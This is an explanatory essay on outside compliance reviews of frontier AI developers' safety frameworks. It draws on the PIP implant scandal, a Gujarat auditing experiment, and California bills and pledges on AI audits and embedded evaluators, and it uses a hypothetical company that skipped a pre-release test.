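The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which need a notified body's assessment before they can carry the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved PIP's quality system and examined its design documents, which specified medical-grade silicone. But for years, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that no authority had approved. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

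TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP eight times over roughly a decade and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or look at PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that employees hid the evidence from the inspectors. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures, and a French court later sent Mas to prison.

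A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also ruled that national law determines whether a certifier that fails in those duties must compensate patients.

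Schmitt lost her case in Germany, but an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The more important consequence for certification was the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

### Why these checks failed

In both cases the company being checked paid the checker. A certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. An assessor can yield to this pressure without taking bribes or being consciously dishonest, by giving the client the benefit of the doubt whenever a record is ambiguous.

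*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that tested how much the payment arrangement matters. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to commission pollution audits. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.

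Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. But it is good evidence that outside auditing works much better when the client doesn't control the auditor.

PIP also benefited from advance notice, which gave its staff time to hide the industrial silicone. Notice matters less for records that a company can't easily alter. If Larkmoor's computers automatically recorded its test dates in a log that nobody could edit, a reviewer could announce her visit a month ahead and still find the gap.

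Even an honest and independent assessor can miss problems if the scope of the review is too narrow. TÜV Rheinland could approve the design documents without learning what was inside the finished implants. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only Larkmoor's framework and organisation chart could correctly conclude that the company has a sensible procedure for approving releases, but not learn whether the company follows it.

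### What a compliance review would involve

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for AI developers. It distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and the Emirati AI company G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by the time the paper appeared.

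No type of firm is an obvious choice to do the work. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets, but have little experience with frontier AI. Specialists such as METR understand the models but, according to Homewood and colleagues, have never conducted a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests that an accounting firm could subcontract a specialist.

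The result of an outside review depends more on the reviewer's access than on who the reviewer is. Homewood and colleagues divide the possible evidence into four tiers, each of which would lead to a quite different review of Larkmoor.

| Tier of evidence | Examples | Would it expose Larkmoor's skipped test? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, published reports | Probably not |
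| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | Possibly, if a test report gives its date |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching people work | Probably, if an engineer speaks frankly |
| Technical | Test results, system logs | Yes, if the reviewer compares the tested and released versions |

The reviewer also has to turn the framework into questions it can answer. One way is to list controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In the paper's example, a company promises to keep its safety case (its argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The reviewer could check whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether they meet after each release. For Larkmoor, one control might be that the tested and released models have the same fingerprint.

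Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for a company's review. At the lowest, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, applies the framework's existing wording and conducts the review whenever the company chooses. The company only has to acknowledge publicly that the review took place. Larkmoor would very probably pass and could then advertise that it had undergone an independent review. Such a review might be useful practice for a company that has never had one, but it would provide very little evidence of whether the company's attestation is true.

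The middle option adds a specialist evaluator, procedural evidence, staff interviews, some controls and an annual schedule. The company publishes the overall result and gives a summary to important customers and government bodies. It also agrees in advance to delay certain actions, such as a release, if it fails in a few key areas. The most ambitious option includes technical evidence and a public summary report. According to the paper, the first two options are feasible for a leading developer's first review.

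Anthropic limits its reviews to procedure, so a reviewer could determine whether the right people approved a release, but not whether their judgement about the risk was sound.

### What the laws and pledges would verify

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require annual outside audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature had dropped the requirement by September.

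Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

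| Arrangement | What it would verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliance review | Whether a developer follows its own framework | The developer picks the reviewer and sets the access |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | A large developer's compliance, through an audit that the law makes compulsory | The developer still commissions the audit |
| Audits dropped from SB 53 | Whether a developer follows its own protocol | A weak protocol is easy to follow |
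| SB 813, as first proposed | Whether a developer meets a private certifier's standards | Certifiers may compete by being lenient |
| AB 1405 | Who the auditors are and whether anyone has accused them of misconduct | It does not require anyone to audit a developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially, what happens inside a developer from day to day | The developer can limit or end the access |

SB 813 would have gone further than the other proposals, because a certifier could set its own standards instead of accepting the developer's. But a developer seeking legal protection would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, much as dubious websites could buy a privacy seal. The main safeguard would have been the attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's approval. AB 1405 would have worked best alongside a law that required audits. A register would not have forced TRUSTe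 to carry out its reviews, but it would have given people who knew about the skipped reviews somewhere to complain.

The newest proposal is to place evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working at Larkmoor in April could have noticed that training was continuing after the biology tests and asked for new tests before the release, whereas an annual reviewer might have arrived eight months later.

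The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They work for the government, have legal rights of access and move to another site after some years so they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. An evaluator who is at Larkmoor by invitation has no such protection. Before trusting her reports, outsiders would need to know who pays her, which meetings and systems she can access, and whether she may speak to a regulator without Larkmoor's permission.

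An earlier draft of SB 53 partly dealt with the last point. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety evaluators from reporting certain dangers and violations to the attorney general. The legislature later removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

Approval by a regulator would be a stronger alternative to all of these. *Certified Safe*, a policy report first published in 2024, proposes that a developer should need permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. It bases the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft, in which the regulator writes requirements and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one. But even the aviation regulator delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX, one of which crashed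 in 2018 and another in 2019.

### Whether standards and auditors are ready

Defenders of self-attestation can reasonably say that nobody yet knows what an AI auditor should measure. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them among the major obstacles to its plan. If a state wrote the wrong tests into law, developers might focus on passing them while more serious dangers went unexamined.

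This objection is strong against approval and audits of whether a model is safe, but much weaker against compliance reviews. A reviewer doesn't need a settled science of biological risk to find out whether Larkmoor repeated a test it promised to repeat. Vague promises remain a problem, but Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment they could not assess. If that list were published, customers would at least know which parts of a framework nobody can check, and the company would face some pressure to rewrite them.

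The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason for delay. The Pentagon expected that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need outside assessments at Level 2. Perhaps a dozen frontier AI companies would need review, so a few good teams could cover the industry. But a small team may depend on one developer for much of its income. Paying reviewers from a common fund and having a regulator assign them, as in the Gujarat experiment, would reduce that dependence but would not increase the number of experts.

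### Secrets and costs

A reviewer also creates another way for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Stolen model weights could do far more damage than a skipped test, so a careless review might increase the danger the framework was meant to reduce.

However, a reviewer can check a great deal without access to the weights. To catch Larkmoor, she needs two dates and two fingerprints. She could read these on a company computer in a locked room while the company records every file she opens. Developers already accept this sort of risk for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, holds an outside certification for information security. Technical tests that require deeper access are harder to justify, so a company could reserve them for cases where the ordinary records are inconsistent.

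The cost objection persuaded the Pentagon, but it is weaker for large AI developers. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million. If a thorough annual review cost $5 million, an invented but fairly generous figure, it would take less than 1% of such a company's revenue. For a five-person parts supplier, the cost of a $200,000 assessment can determine whether it stays in the defence business. A month's delay may worry an AI developer more than the fee, particularly if it has promised to hold back a release until it passes the review. An embedded evaluator could avoid some of that delay by reviewing records continuously.

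### When a pass means very little

The most serious objection is that a poor outside review can be worse than none. People know to treat a company's own statement with some suspicion, but may stop asking questions once an auditor has signed it. Women who received PIP breast implants had little reason to doubt a product that a well-known certifier had approved.

Suppose 100 companies each claim to follow their safety frameworks, and 20 of the claims are false. Reviewers examine all 100 and never accuse an honest company. If they catch half of the false claims, 90 companies pass and 10 of those are in breach, so the chance that a passing company's claim is false is about 11%, down from 20% before the review. If they catch only one false claim in ten, 98 companies pass and 18 of those are in breach, so the chance is still about 18%. Customers who treated a pass from this weaker review as proof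 of compliance would be badly misled.

They can't tell the two kinds apart from the word "passed". They would need to know what the reviewer saw and what the company refused to show. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required some of this for outside risk assessments. Developers would have had to publish how much access they gave an assessor before release, whether the assessor was independent and what limits they placed on the work. The version analysed in September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.
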